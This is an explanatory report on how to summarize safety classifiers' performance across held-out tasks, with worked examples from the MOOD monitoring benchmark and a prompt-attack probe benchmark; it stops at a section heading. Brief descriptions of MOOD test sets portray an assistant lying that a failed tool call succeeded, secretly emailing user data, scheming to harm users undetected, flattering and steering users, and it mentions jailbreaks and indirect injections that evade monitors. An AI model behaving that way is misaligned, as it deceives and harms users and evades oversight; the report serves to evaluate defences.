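# How to Summarize a Safety Classifier's Generalization Across Held-Out Tasks

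## What it means to say that a safety classifier generalizes

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts, responses or whole conversations as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use these classifiers alongside the main model and block, reroute or review whatever they flag. Some classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned on labeled examples to judge text. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, explain that a second language model can be precise, but running it at every step adds cost and delay. A probe reuses computation the main model has already done, so it can score every token (a word or part of a word) as it appears.

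Papers on safety classifiers often report that a method generalizes, meaning that it works on kinds of text absent from its training data. The evidence is usually a table with one row per test set, which the paper then summarizes in a sentence. That sentence might report the average gain in recall, or that the new method beat the old one on six of seven test sets. Different ways of summarizing the same table can lead to different conclusions.

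### What the training data leaves out

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, behind classifiers that look for dangerous requests and outputs. Anthropic set these classifiers to trigger even on some requests that were probably harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past the safeguards and get it to point out software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the breach minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

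The 99% figure applies to a technique the company had already seen. A classifier generalizes if it works on material its developers did not have when they trained it.

A safety classifier will always encounter inputs unlike its training data. People who want harmful help keep devising new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety measures. Developers keep giving models new tools and longer tasks, which lead to conversations unlike those in older safety data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that probes perform poorly on very long inputs and on conversations with many turns.

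*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, splits each task into steps that look innocent one by one. No guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. With all the steps in view, the best model flagged only 27%. Three Qwen3Guard models flagged between 15% and 17%, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The paper suggests that the models are limited by their training data rather than their size. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the comparison varied only the models' size, not their training data.

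### Scores and thresholds

Most safety classifiers output a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system flags the text. This threshold is the operating point. Four measures come up again and again:

- Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that the classifier flags.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half.
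- F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe.

Suppose a test set holds 200 unsafe messages and 1,000 safe ones, and the classifier flags 150 of the unsafe messages and 10 of the safe ones. Its recall is 75% and its false positive rate is 1%. Its precision is 150/160, or about 94%, which gives an F1 of 0.83. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but cannot reduce either. It would not change AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank the messages.

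Safety work especially emphasizes low false positive rates because most traffic is harmless. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 wrongly flagged conversations, and as Alfano and colleagues point out, a monitor that blocks too many conversations makes the service unusable. Many papers therefore fix the false positive rate and measure recall at that rate. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) studies how to phrase the instruction that precedes a probe's reading. Its main measure is AUC, but it also reports recall at a 1% false positive rate, which David and Fomin describe as the strict operating point at which a deployed guardrail runs.

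### Testing on held-out tasks

Researchers usually test a classifier by pooling all the available data, setting aside a random part before training, and scoring the classifier on that part. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the pool into five parts and train and test five times, using a different part as the test set each time. Both are in-distribution tests because the test messages, though new, come from the same collections as the training messages and share their authors, formatting and phrasing.

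A held-out test uses a collection that contributed nothing to training. It is usually harder than a test drawn from the training collections, because what the classifier learned about the look of those collections may not help on another. In this report, a held-out task is one such test set and its metric, and it occupies one row of a results table.

Holding out a collection means giving up its training data, and good collections are scarce. Leave-one-dataset-out testing gets round this by rotation. The researcher trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, puts it back, and repeats until every dataset has had its turn. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, writes the score for dataset D_i as

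LODO_i = Metric(f_{D∖D_i}, D_i),

where D is the whole collection of datasets and f_{D∖D_i} is the classifier trained on everything in D except D_i. The idea comes from research on domain generalization, where leaving out one domain at a time was already standard, and Fomin carried it over to single datasets of malicious prompts. David and Fomin later applied it to 13 benchmarks. Another paper on detecting prompt attacks, *Confidently Wrong* (2026), points to further recent work that uses the procedure and argues that standard splits overstate how good detectors are.

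Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation with 17 datasets requires training 17 classifiers, which takes minutes per classifier for a simple probe but can be impractical for a large guard model. The 17 scores also belong to 17 slightly different classifiers. A company would deploy none of them, because it would normally train its classifier on all the data. The scores are therefore evidence about a way of building classifiers, and only indirectly about any single classifier built that way.

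### Gains and four ways to summarize them

A paper may claim that a classifier scores well on held-out tasks, or that a new method scores better there than an old one. Claims of improvement need a baseline. For held-out task i, write the gain as

δ_i = (score of the new method on task i) − (score of the baseline on task i),

in percentage points. If the baseline catches 40% of the unsafe conversations in some test set and the new method catches 46%, then δ_i = +6. With k held-out tasks the results table becomes a list of k numbers, δ_1 to δ_k, and four summaries of that list are in common use or ought to be:

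- The mean gain is (δ_1 + … + δ_k)/k. How much does the method help on average, if every task counts the same?
- Breadth is the number, or the share, of tasks with δ_i > 0. On how many of the tasks does the method help at all?
- The worst case is the smallest of the δ_i. What is the least the method adds on any task, or the most it takes away? One can also take the worst case over scores instead of gains, and then the question is where the new method remains weakest.
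- The between-task spread, written τ, is the standard deviation of the true gains across tasks. How much does the benefit depend on which task one happens to look at?

The word "true" in the last item matters because each reported gain comes from a limited number of test conversations. A second sample would give a slightly different δ_i even with the same classifier and task. τ excludes this sampling noise and measures only the differences that would remain with unlimited test data.

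Any of the four can simply describe the tasks in the table. But someone who says that a method generalizes usually also means that its results on those tasks are evidence about tasks outside the table. To judge that claim, the reader has to know how the test sets were put together and what the training data contained.

### The MOOD benchmark

Most of the worked examples below come from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which presents the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). MOOD is motivated by the difficulty of testing off-the-shelf guard models on unfamiliar failures. These models were trained on vast amounts of safety data, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them, and any that a benchmark did find would probably end up in the next generation's training data.

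Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by training their own guard models on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations, each labeled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. A language model wrote responses at various target levels of harmful intent, and a second model scored how harmful the responses actually were. Another 533,620 examples of ordinary instruction following are available for training. The training data deliberately excludes seven kinds of failure, and each has its own test set.

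In four of the seven, the prompt itself is unlike those in training:

- Jailbreaks are harmful requests in disguise, for example in a simple cipher.
- In the missing-tools set the assistant deceives the user about function calls. In one conversation it tries to create a music playlist, gets an error message back, and tells the user that the playlist is ready.
- In the hidden-tool-calls set the assistant does something nobody asked for and keeps quiet about it. Asked whether 17 is a prime number, it emails the user's stored data to someone and then answers the question.
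- Insecure code consists of programming answers with security flaws.

In the other three sets, the prompts are familiar but the responses are strange. In the scheming set, the assistant reasons in writing about how to harm the user without being detected. In the sycophancy set, it gives extreme flattery. In the controlling set, it subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

Feng and colleagues tested how well the exclusion held by having a language model check samples of the training data for the defining property of each test set. Matches were mostly rare, and the researchers attributed most of them to errors by the checking model. The highest rate, 7.8% of the labelled training sample, was for the controlling set. The plain guard model also does best on that set, so similar material in training may account for some of its success there. The exclusion covers only the training that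 the researchers did themselves. The underlying language models had already been trained on a large part of the internet, which surely included jailbreaks and flattery. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn what counts as unsafe mostly from later training, which the researchers did control.

The metric is recall at a 1% false positive rate. For each method, Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that it flags 1% of a test set of safe conversations from the same source as the training data. That set has 2,160 conversations, so about 22 of them are flagged. They then use the same threshold for all seven held-out sets.

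The two upgrades examined here both add a detector of unfamiliar text to the guard model. The guard model scores how unsafe a conversation is, while the detectors score how different it is from the safe conversations in the training data:

- The perplexity detector measures how improbable the wording is, token by token, according to a language model trained on those safe conversations. It responds strongly when many words are unusual, as in gushing praise. One odd function call in a long and ordinary conversation barely moves the average.
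- The Mahalanobis detector works with the guard model's activations. The safe training conversations form a cloud of points in the space of activations, and the detector measures how far a new conversation lies from the centre of that cloud. It counts distance in units of the cloud's own width, so a step in a direction where safe conversations vary little counts for more than the same step in a direction where they vary a lot.

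The final score is the guard model's score plus λ times the detector's score, where λ is as large as it can be without lowering recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. No held-out data is used to choose λ. Upgrade A averages the two detectors' scores after putting them on a common scale, and upgrade B uses only the Mahalanobis detector. Each upgrade's threshold is set separately at the same 1% rate, so an upgrade can miss conversations that the guard model alone caught, as well as catch new ones.

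These are the results of Feng and colleagues for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google with about nine billion parameters:

| Held-out task | Conversations | Guard model's recall (%) | Gain of upgrade A (points) | Gain of upgrade B (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3 | +23.7 | +18.4 |
| Missing tools | 1,458 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | 2.8 | −0.6 | +5.7 |
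| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1 | +14.3 | +10.6 |
| Sycophancy | 2,203 | 49.9 | +10.0 | +3.9 |
| Controlling | 1,499 | 82.7 | +7.0 | +5.1 |

The paper reports an average recall of 38.8% for the guard model, but that average includes an eighth set, made up of unsafe conversations like those in training, on which recall is 90.8%. The average over the seven held-out sets alone is 31.3%. The table above uses the paper's figures, but the benchmark's public website, the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, shows much higher recall on missing tools, at 17.4% rather than 2.7% for upgrade B and 6.6% rather than 0.7% for upgrade A. The two sources agree to within about 0.3 points on the other six held-out tasks.

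The 1% rate holds only for safe conversations of a familiar kind. Feng and colleagues also ran the monitors on safe conversations translated into Swahili. The plain guard model flagged none, while upgrade A flagged 97.8% and upgrade B 98.4%, as one might expect of detectors built to react to unfamiliar text. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data lowered upgrade B's rate to 7.6% without changing average recall. The fix therefore takes little data once somebody has noticed the problem, but the gains in the table do not account for false alarms on new kinds of harmless text.

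### Fomin's benchmark of prompt attacks

MOOD keeps one training set fixed and withholds all seven failures at once, whereas the benchmark by Max Fomin, of the security company Zenity, is designed to hold out each dataset in turn. Fomin trained probes on 18 public datasets of prompt attacks and benign text. Two of them, Gandalf and Mosscap, contain attempts to extract a secret password under the same system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), so he merged Gandalf's 114 examples into Mosscap. That leaves 17 evaluation datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious.

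Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests, and a set published under the name yanismiraoui contains jailbreaks in several languages. InjecAgent and LLMail contain indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in tool outputs or emails that the model processes for a user. The sixth is Mosscap. Five other datasets are entirely benign: the Enron email archive and four collections of everyday questions and instructions called OpenOrca, Dolly, 10k Prompts and SoftAge.

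The remaining six datasets contain both classes. Malicious examples make up between 30% and 50% of four of them (SafeGuard, Deepset, Qualifire and Jayavibhav), but about 91% of WildJailbreak and 95% of BIPIA, another collection of indirect injections. The datasets also vary widely in size. HarmBench has 400 examples and BIPIA has 15,000, and BIPIA, Mosscap and LLMail together contain about 70% of all the malicious examples. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so a probe cannot raise a false alarm on AdvBench, which has no safe text, or miss an attack in the Enron archive, which has no attacks.

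## Making scores comparable before combining them

Averaging gains treats a point on one task as equal to a point on any other, which can mislead, as the MOOD results show. Upgrade B adds 5.7 points of recall on hidden tool calls and 5.1 points on the controlling set. On hidden tool calls, recall rises from 2.8% to 8.5%, so the monitor catches three times as many unsafe conversations but still misses more than nine in ten. On the controlling set, recall rises from 82.7% to 87.8%, which cuts missed conversations by about 30%.

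### Scales for a gain

Besides raw points, two other scales are available. Relative change divides the gain in points by the old score. Log odds are less familiar outside statistics. If a monitor catches a share p of the unsafe conversations, the odds of a catch are p/(1 − p), and the gain is

ln(p_new/(1 − p_new)) − ln(p_old/(1 − p_old)).

Going from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log odds, and so does going from 73% to 88%. The same step covers fewer percentage points as a score approaches 0% or 100%.

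Here are upgrade B's gains on all three scales, worked out from the recall figures of Feng and colleagues:

| Held-out task | Recall before and after (%) | Points | Relative change | Log odds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 → 64.7 | +18.4 | +40% | +0.75 |
| Scheming | 37.1 → 47.7 | +10.6 | +29% | +0.44 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 → 8.5 | +5.7 | +204% | +1.17 |
| Controlling | 82.7 → 87.8 | +5.1 | +6% | +0.41 |
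| Sycophancy | 49.9 → 53.8 | +3.9 | +8% | +0.16 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 → 2.7 | +2.1 | +350% | +1.53 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 → 1.8 | +1.8 | infinite | infinite |

Jailbreaks have by far the largest gain in points, but both tool sets have larger gains on the other two scales. Insecure code has the smallest gain in points, but its gain on the other two scales is infinite because the guard model alone caught none of it.

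Insecure code shows a floor effect. The task is so hard that both methods score close to zero, so even a real difference between them amounts to only a few points. A ceiling effect is the same problem near 100%. When Fomin replaced his standard probe with a small neural network, accuracy on the held-out Dolly questions, which are all harmless, rose from 99.6% to 99.8%. The largest possible gain was 0.4 points. But this 0.2-point gain halved the false alarms, from about 40 to about 20 in 10,000 questions, and in log odds it was twice as large as the network's 5-point gain on the password attacks in Mosscap.

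The choice of scale can reverse a published finding. Using a larger monitor built on the open model Qwen2.5 32B, Feng and colleagues concluded that the Mahalanobis detector helps most on test sets whose activations lie far from those of familiar conversations, such as insecure code and the two tool sets. They measured the help as relative change and wrote "+∞%" wherever the guard model had caught nothing, including for a rise from 0.0% to 0.4% on hidden tool calls. In percentage points, however, the three distant sets gained between 0.4 and 3.2, while sycophancy and controlling, which lie closer to the familiar data, gained 6.5 and 6.2. On the log-odds scale, the original conclusion still holds for missing tools, the only one of the three distant sets where the guard model caught anything.

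Log odds also cause problems when catch rates are near zero. Statisticians often add a small constant to every count to avoid an infinite result, but the result then depends on the constant. On insecure code, upgrade B raises the number of catches from zero to about 36 among 1,998 conversations. Adding 0.5 to each count of catches and misses gives a log odds gain of 4.3, while adding 0.1 gives 5.9. When counts are small, a few catches can also change the log odds gain considerably. The guard model caught nine of the 1,458 missing-tools conversations. Had it caught six, upgrade B's gain would have been only 0.2 percentage points larger, but its log odds gain would have risen from 1.5 to 1.9.

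Percentage points are the right scale for someone who wants to know how many more harmful conversations a monitor will catch, since a five-point gain means five more in every hundred wherever recall started. Log odds suit the question of whether a method has a similar effect on easy and hard tasks. Relative change is the hardest to defend because it depends on whether one counts catches or misses. On the controlling set, for example, upgrade B increases catches by 6% and reduces misses by 30%. In log odds, these two changes are always the same size. If a paper reports both scores for each task, rather than the gain alone, readers can calculate the change on whichever scale they need.

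### F1 and the share of unsafe examples

With F1, two tasks can give different scores even when the classifier behaves identically on both. Take a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and test it on two sets of 2,000 texts:

| | Half the texts unsafe | 5% of the texts unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe texts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Unsafe texts flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Safe texts | 1,000 | 1,900 |
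| Safe texts flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 94% | 46% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Recall and the false positive rate are the same in both columns. F1 falls because precision depends on how many safe texts there are to flag by mistake. If π is the share of unsafe texts, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Gains in F1 have the same problem. Suppose a new method cuts the false positive rate from 5% to 2% without changing recall. F1 rises by 1.4 points on the balanced set and by 15.2 points on the set with a smaller share of unsafe texts. An average of the two gains would mostly reflect how many unsafe texts the builders of each set chose to include.

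Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by their average F1 on three test sets, weighted equally so that the largest, ToxicChat, does not dominate. But about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, while 44% of the prompts in another set, XSTest, are unsafe (200 of 450). The imaginary classifier above would score about 0.65 on ToxicChat and 0.86 on XSTest, and a reader could easily mistake the difference for a weakness on real user traffic. Artificial Analysis avoids much of the confusion by also publishing recall and specificity (100% minus the false positive rate).

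Accuracy has a similar defect. Fomin reports it for every dataset, but accuracy is the same as recall on datasets that contain only attacks, and the same as specificity on datasets that contain only benign examples. On BIPIA, where 95% of the examples are malicious, a probe that flagged everything would score 95%.

### The same threshold on new data

Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate, as MOOD does, removes the effect of class balance. But the developer has to set the threshold on some collection of safe text, and the same threshold may give a quite different false positive rate on another collection.

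At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probes flagged very different shares of the benign datasets: 0.4% of the Dolly questions, 2.0% of OpenOrca, 4.9% of SoftAge, 7.6% of 10k Prompts and 17.4% of the Enron emails. Each dataset was left out of training when it was tested. Fomin also found that the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. Class balance explains part of this range, since flagging everything in BIPIA would give an F1 of about 0.98, but it doesn't explain the low threshold on Deepset, where 37% of the examples are malicious. A developer could not pick these thresholds in advance, because finding them takes labeled examples from the new dataset.

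MOOD's Swahili test isolates the problem because Feng and colleagues kept each monitor's usual threshold and changed only the language of the 500 safe conversations. They tested the guard model, the two upgrades, the perplexity detector without the Mahalanobis detector, and a variant in which a language model rates its own uncertainty about whether a conversation is acceptable. The recall column includes the familiar unsafe set.

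| Monitor | Average recall (%) | False positives on Swahili (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guard model alone | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| With uncertainty ratings | 41.2 | 1.1 |
| With perplexity detector | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| With both detectors (upgrade A) | 45.7 | 97.8 |
| With Mahalanobis detector (upgrade B) | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| Upgrade B, after adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data | 44.8 | 7.6 |

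Upgrade B looks the same before and after the repair if we compare only recall. Recall counts only unsafe conversations, so averaging it over unsafe tasks does not measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every conversation would score 100% on every unsafe task. The 1% limit is meant to rule out such monitors, but it applies only to familiar safe text.

The number of extra false alarms depends on the traffic. If one safe conversation in a hundred were in Swahili, or in some other form that set off the detector as strongly, the unrepaired upgrade B would flag about 2% of safe traffic instead of 1%, and if one in ten were, it would flag almost 11%. The repaired version still flags Swahili at more than seven times the intended rate, and nobody has shown that 20 Swahili conversations help with any other unfamiliar text.

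The guard model's 0% could mean that it recognizes harmless Swahili as harmless, or that it hardly flags anything in Swahili, harmful or not. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so we can't use it to tell which.

Even on familiar text, the size of a gain depends on the threshold the developer sets. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues repeat their comparison at three false positive rates. Upgrade B raises average recall by 1.2 points at a rate of 0.5%, 4.3 points at 1% and 12.2 points at 2%. (Its recall at 1% is 1.7 points lower in the appendix than in the main results.) Upgrade A is ahead of upgrade B at 0.5% and 1% but behind it at 2%. The 0.5% threshold is based on only about 11 flagged conversations, so the order there could easily be due to chance.

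Comparing classifiers at different operating points can even get the direction of a gain wrong. Fomin grouped the attacks in his benchmark by category and measured how many his probes detected at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. He compared them with PromptGuard 2, a small text classifier from Meta, which flags only 0.4% of benign text. He then raised the probes' threshold until they had the same false positive rate:

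| Attack category | Probes at 0.5 (%) | Probes at 0.9 (%) | Probes at matched rate (%) | PromptGuard 2 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 69.7 | 64.7 | 45.8 | 36.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 71.2 | 59.5 | 20.4 | 48.5 |
| Indirect injection | 66.7 | 53.1 | 20.5 | 37.3 |
| Agentic (injection through tools) | 99.2 | 91.5 | 24.3 | – |
| Password extraction | 79.2 | 68.7 | 11.5 | 100.0 |
| Mixed datasets | 83.3 | 74.9 | – | 54.5 |
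| *Benign text flagged* | *6.8* | *3.7* | *0.4* | *0.4* |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers detection by 5 points on harmful requests and almost 14 on indirect injection, so no single correction would convert results at one threshold into results at the other. The probes beat PromptGuard 2 on jailbreaks by 23 points at 0.5 but lose by 28 at the matched rate. They also lose on indirect injection at the matched rate, although Fomin lists a lead there among the paper's contributions. The probes do beat LlamaGuard, another Meta classifier, on indirect injection. At LlamaGuard's rate of flagging 3.0% of benign text, they detect 60.4% of the injections and LlamaGuard detects 27.4%.

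That 60.4% is inconsistent with the 53.1% in the table. A threshold that flags 3.0% is stricter than one that flags 3.7%, so it cannot catch more attacks. Perhaps the two analyses grouped the datasets differently. The counts of flagged and unflagged texts in each dataset would resolve the discrepancy.

### How medicine combines diagnostic tests

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with blood tests and X-rays. Dozens of studies may evaluate one test, each with its own patients and sometimes its own cut-off for a positive result. *Technical Support Document 25* (Derezea, Ades and colleagues, 2024) explains how to combine such studies for NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and tests for the health service in England. In classifier terms, sensitivity is recall and prevalence is the share of unsafe texts.

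The first recommendation is to combine sensitivity and specificity rather than precision, because precision depends heavily on prevalence. Users can then calculate precision from the combined values for whatever prevalence they expect. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a precision of only about 7% on traffic where one conversation in a thousand is unsafe.

The second option is to combine the two measures jointly. Moving the cut-off improves one measure and worsens the other, so when studies use different cut-offs, those that do better on one measure tend to do worse on the other. Averaging each measure separately loses the information in this relationship. The usual tool is the bivariate random-effects model, which Reitsma and colleagues introduced in 2005. It extends the ordinary random-effects model from one outcome per study to two.

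In the terms of safety classifiers, the input is a two-by-two table for each task: unsafe texts flagged and missed, and safe texts flagged and passed. Suppose task i has U_i unsafe texts and S_i safe ones, and the classifier's true recall and false positive rate on that kind of text are r_i and f_i. The number of flags in each group then varies by chance as

unsafe texts flagged ~ Binomial(U_i, r_i),
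safe texts flagged ~ Binomial(S_i, f_i).

Because the model works with counts, a task with no catches, like insecure code, needs no added constant. The model assumes that the log odds of r_i and f_i follow a two-dimensional normal distribution across tasks. That distribution has five parameters: the means m_1 (for recall) and m_2 (for the false positive rate), the standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2, and the correlation ρ.

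Fitting the model gives estimates of all five. Converting m_1 and m_2 back from log odds gives the recall and false positive rate of a typical task, strictly the median one. The model also gives a region around that point that shows the joint uncertainty, and a larger region where the result for a new task should fall. The third output is a summary ROC curve. An ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the summary version describes the typical trade-off across tasks. In the version that Derezea and colleagues recommend, it is a straight line in log odds:

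log odds of recall = m_1 + (σ_1/σ_2) × (log odds of false positive rate − m_2).

If ρ equals 1, every task lies on this one curve and the tasks differ only in where the threshold falls. If ρ is much lower, the classifier is better at some tasks than at others, and adjusting the thresholds would not make its performance on them equal.

One of the worked examples in Derezea and colleagues closely resembles Fomin's benign datasets. Nineteen studies tested a blood marker for acute heart failure, all at a cut-off of about 100 nanograms per litre. The summary sensitivity was 95% and the summary specificity 63%. But specificity, and therefore the false positive rate, varied widely between studies despite the shared cut-off. The estimated σ_2 of 1.09 implies a specificity between about 17% and 94% in most studies. In a second example, 45 studies of X-rays for early tooth decay had no numerical cut-off,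 since each reader decided what counted as decay. Derezea and colleagues added the summary curve for this example. The estimated correlation was 0.52, too low for differences between readers' cut-offs to explain all the variation.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, covers these methods in its *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Deeks, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2023). A supplement, *Code for undertaking meta-analysis* (Takwoingi, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2023), includes programs that fit the bivariate model.

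Using the model would require classifier papers to publish the four counts for every held-out task, along with the threshold. When counts are missing, readers can sometimes reconstruct them from other reported measures, using equations that Taylor, Mahtani and Aronson (2021) point to in *Extracting data from diagnostic test accuracy studies for meta-analysis*. Recall, the false positive rate and the number of texts in each class are enough, but accuracy alone is not. For example, Fomin's probe made about 270 errors on the 8,236 examples in SafeGuard. Those errors could all be misses, which would mean 89% recall and no false alarms, or all false alarms, which would mean the probe caught every attack but flagged almost 5% of the safe texts.

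Each task also needs both safe and unsafe texts, which is a harder requirement to meet. Only six of Fomin's 17 datasets have both, and none of MOOD's seven held-out sets do. MOOD would need harmless counterparts that are just as unfamiliar, such as texts in which an assistant gets an error message from a tool and reports it honestly, or programming answers without security flaws. Testing on these sets would also show whether a detector reacts to the deception and the flaws or merely to tools and code.

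Unlike doctors, classifier researchers can easily rerun a test at a different threshold. Derezea and colleagues describe a second model that combines results at several numerical thresholds per study, and papers could supply all the data it needs by releasing the score and label of every test text. Those data would also help with summarizing gains. A gain compares two classifiers on the same texts, but the bivariate model, as Derezea and colleagues present it, summarizes one test at a time, and separate tables of counts cannot show whether both classifiers caught the same texts.

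Six or seven tasks will probably still be too few to estimate five parameters well, and the estimates of σ_1, σ_2 and ρ may be little more than guesses. For small collections of studies, Derezea and colleagues suggest either simplifying the model, for instance by assuming that σ_1 and σ_2 are equal, or using outside evidence about how much such tests usually vary.

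## The mean gain

Reports on guard models usually lead with a single average. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, which describes a guard model with four billion parameters, highlights an average F1 of 92.1 across seven benchmarks, 5.1 points above the strongest rival, PolyGuard-Qwen. *PGuard* (2026) leads with the highest average F1 among guardrails of its type, 0.858 for one version. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) claims the best average F1 on held-out benchmarks for its model LLaDA-Guard, which scored 84.91 against 84.83 for the older WildGuard. The comparison by Artificial Analysis also leads with an average F1, over three test sets.

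LLaDA-Guard's mean lead over WildGuard is only 0.08 points, or about 0.6 points summed over the seven benchmarks, so if WildGuard had scored 0.6 points higher on any one of them, the lead would have disappeared. HaloGuard's mean lead over PolyGuard-Qwen is much larger, but about three quarters of it comes from OpenAI's moderation set, where it leads by 13.3 points, and ToxicChat, where it leads by 13.0. On the other five benchmarks its lead averages 1.8 points, and on one of those, Aegis, it trails by 2.3. According to the technical report, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), its training corpus includes some material imported from benchmarks, so the seven may not all be strictly held out.

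### Three ways to weight the tasks

A mean gain needs a weight w_i for every task, with the weights adding up to 1:

mean gain = w_1δ_1 + w_2δ_2 + … + w_kδ_k.

Three choices are common. In the table, n_i is the number of test conversations in task i, and s_i is the standard error of the gain δ_i, which measures how much the gain would vary from one sample of conversations to the next.

| Weights | Formula | Question the mean answers |
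|---|---|---|
| Equal | w_i = 1/k | How much does the method help on a task picked at random from the table? |
| Sample size | w_i = n_i / (n_1 + … + n_k) | How much does it help on a conversation picked at random from all the test sets together? |
| Inverse variance | w_i = (1/s_i²) / (1/s_1² + … + 1/s_k²) | If the true gain were the same on every task, what would be the best estimate of it? |

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of how long a task AI models can complete, describes choosing weights as essentially choosing which distribution of problems to average over. Many papers call an average that weights tasks equally a macro average, and one that weights them by sample size a micro average. The two agree when all the tasks have the same sample size. Otherwise they estimate different quantities, as the robotics paper *Flow-Support-Weighted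 Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026) points out.

On MOOD, equal weights put upgrade A (both detectors) ahead of upgrade B (the Mahalanobis detector only):

A: (23.7 + 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.6 + 14.3 + 10.0 + 7.0)/7 = 55.1/7 = +7.9

B: (18.4 + 2.1 + 5.7 + 1.8 + 10.6 + 3.9 + 5.1)/7 = 47.6/7 = +6.8

These differ from the averages that Feng and colleagues report, which count the familiar unsafe set as an eighth task. For upgrade A, the published average is (274.5 + 91.1)/8 = 45.7%, where 274.5 is the sum of the seven held-out recalls and 91.1 is the recall on the familiar set. The guard model's published average is 38.8%. Over the seven held-out sets alone, mean recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Including the familiar set makes both monitors look better on unfamiliar failures than they are. It also shrinks the upgrade's gain from 7.9 points to 6.9, because recall on the familiar set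 was already above 90% and had little room to rise.

The other two weighting schemes give quite different means. Here is the share of the weight that each task receives, with the resulting mean gains in the last two rows:

| Held-out task | Equal | Sample size | Inverse variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 14.3% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Missing tools | 14.3% | 14.2% | 22.9% |
| Hidden tool calls | 14.3% | 14.5% | 6.2% |
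| Insecure code | 14.3% | 19.5% | 68.0% |
| Scheming | 14.3% | 9.8% | 0.4% |
| Sycophancy | 14.3% | 21.5% | 0.9% |
| Controlling | 14.3% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| *Mean gain of A* | *+7.9* | *+6.0* | *+0.7* |
| *Mean gain of B* | *+6.8* | *+5.2* | *+2.5* |

The inverse-variance shares are for upgrade A, and those for B are similar. They are approximate because the calculation assumes that the two recall figures for each task are independent. Both monitors judged the same conversations, so the exact standard error depends on how many conversations only one monitor caught, which the paper does not report.

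Inverse-variance weighting reverses the order of the upgrades because the standard error of a recall figure shrinks as recall approaches zero. The standard error of the gain is 2.8 points on jailbreaks but under 0.2 points on insecure code, where the guard model catches nothing and upgrade A catches 0.6%. Insecure code therefore gets more than 260 times the weight of jailbreaks, mostly because neither monitor catches much of it. Gains that range from −0.6 to +23.7 rule out a single true gain shared by every task, which this weighting assumes. Meta-analysts who expect true effects to differ add the between-task variance τ² to each s_i², which makes the weights closer to equal.

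*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), which tests how well AI agents reproduce the results of studies on people, rejects inverse-variance weights for a similar reason. A benchmark covers distinct tasks instead of measuring one quantity repeatedly. With those weights, a single very precise study could dominate the score and hide failures on smaller, equally important studies.

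Sample-size weights are less neutral than they look, because a dataset's size need not reflect how common or important its task is. MOOD has nearly four times as many sycophancy conversations as jailbreaks (2,203 against 583), but this doesn't show that sycophancy is four times as common or as important. In the comparison by Artificial Analysis, sample-size weights would have given ToxicChat 70% of the total and XSTest 6%. Equal weights raise XSTest to a third, so each of its 450 handwritten prompts counts about 11 times as much as each of ToxicChat's 5,083, even though ToxicChat is the only one of the three sets that consists of real user traffic.

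### Weights from expected traffic

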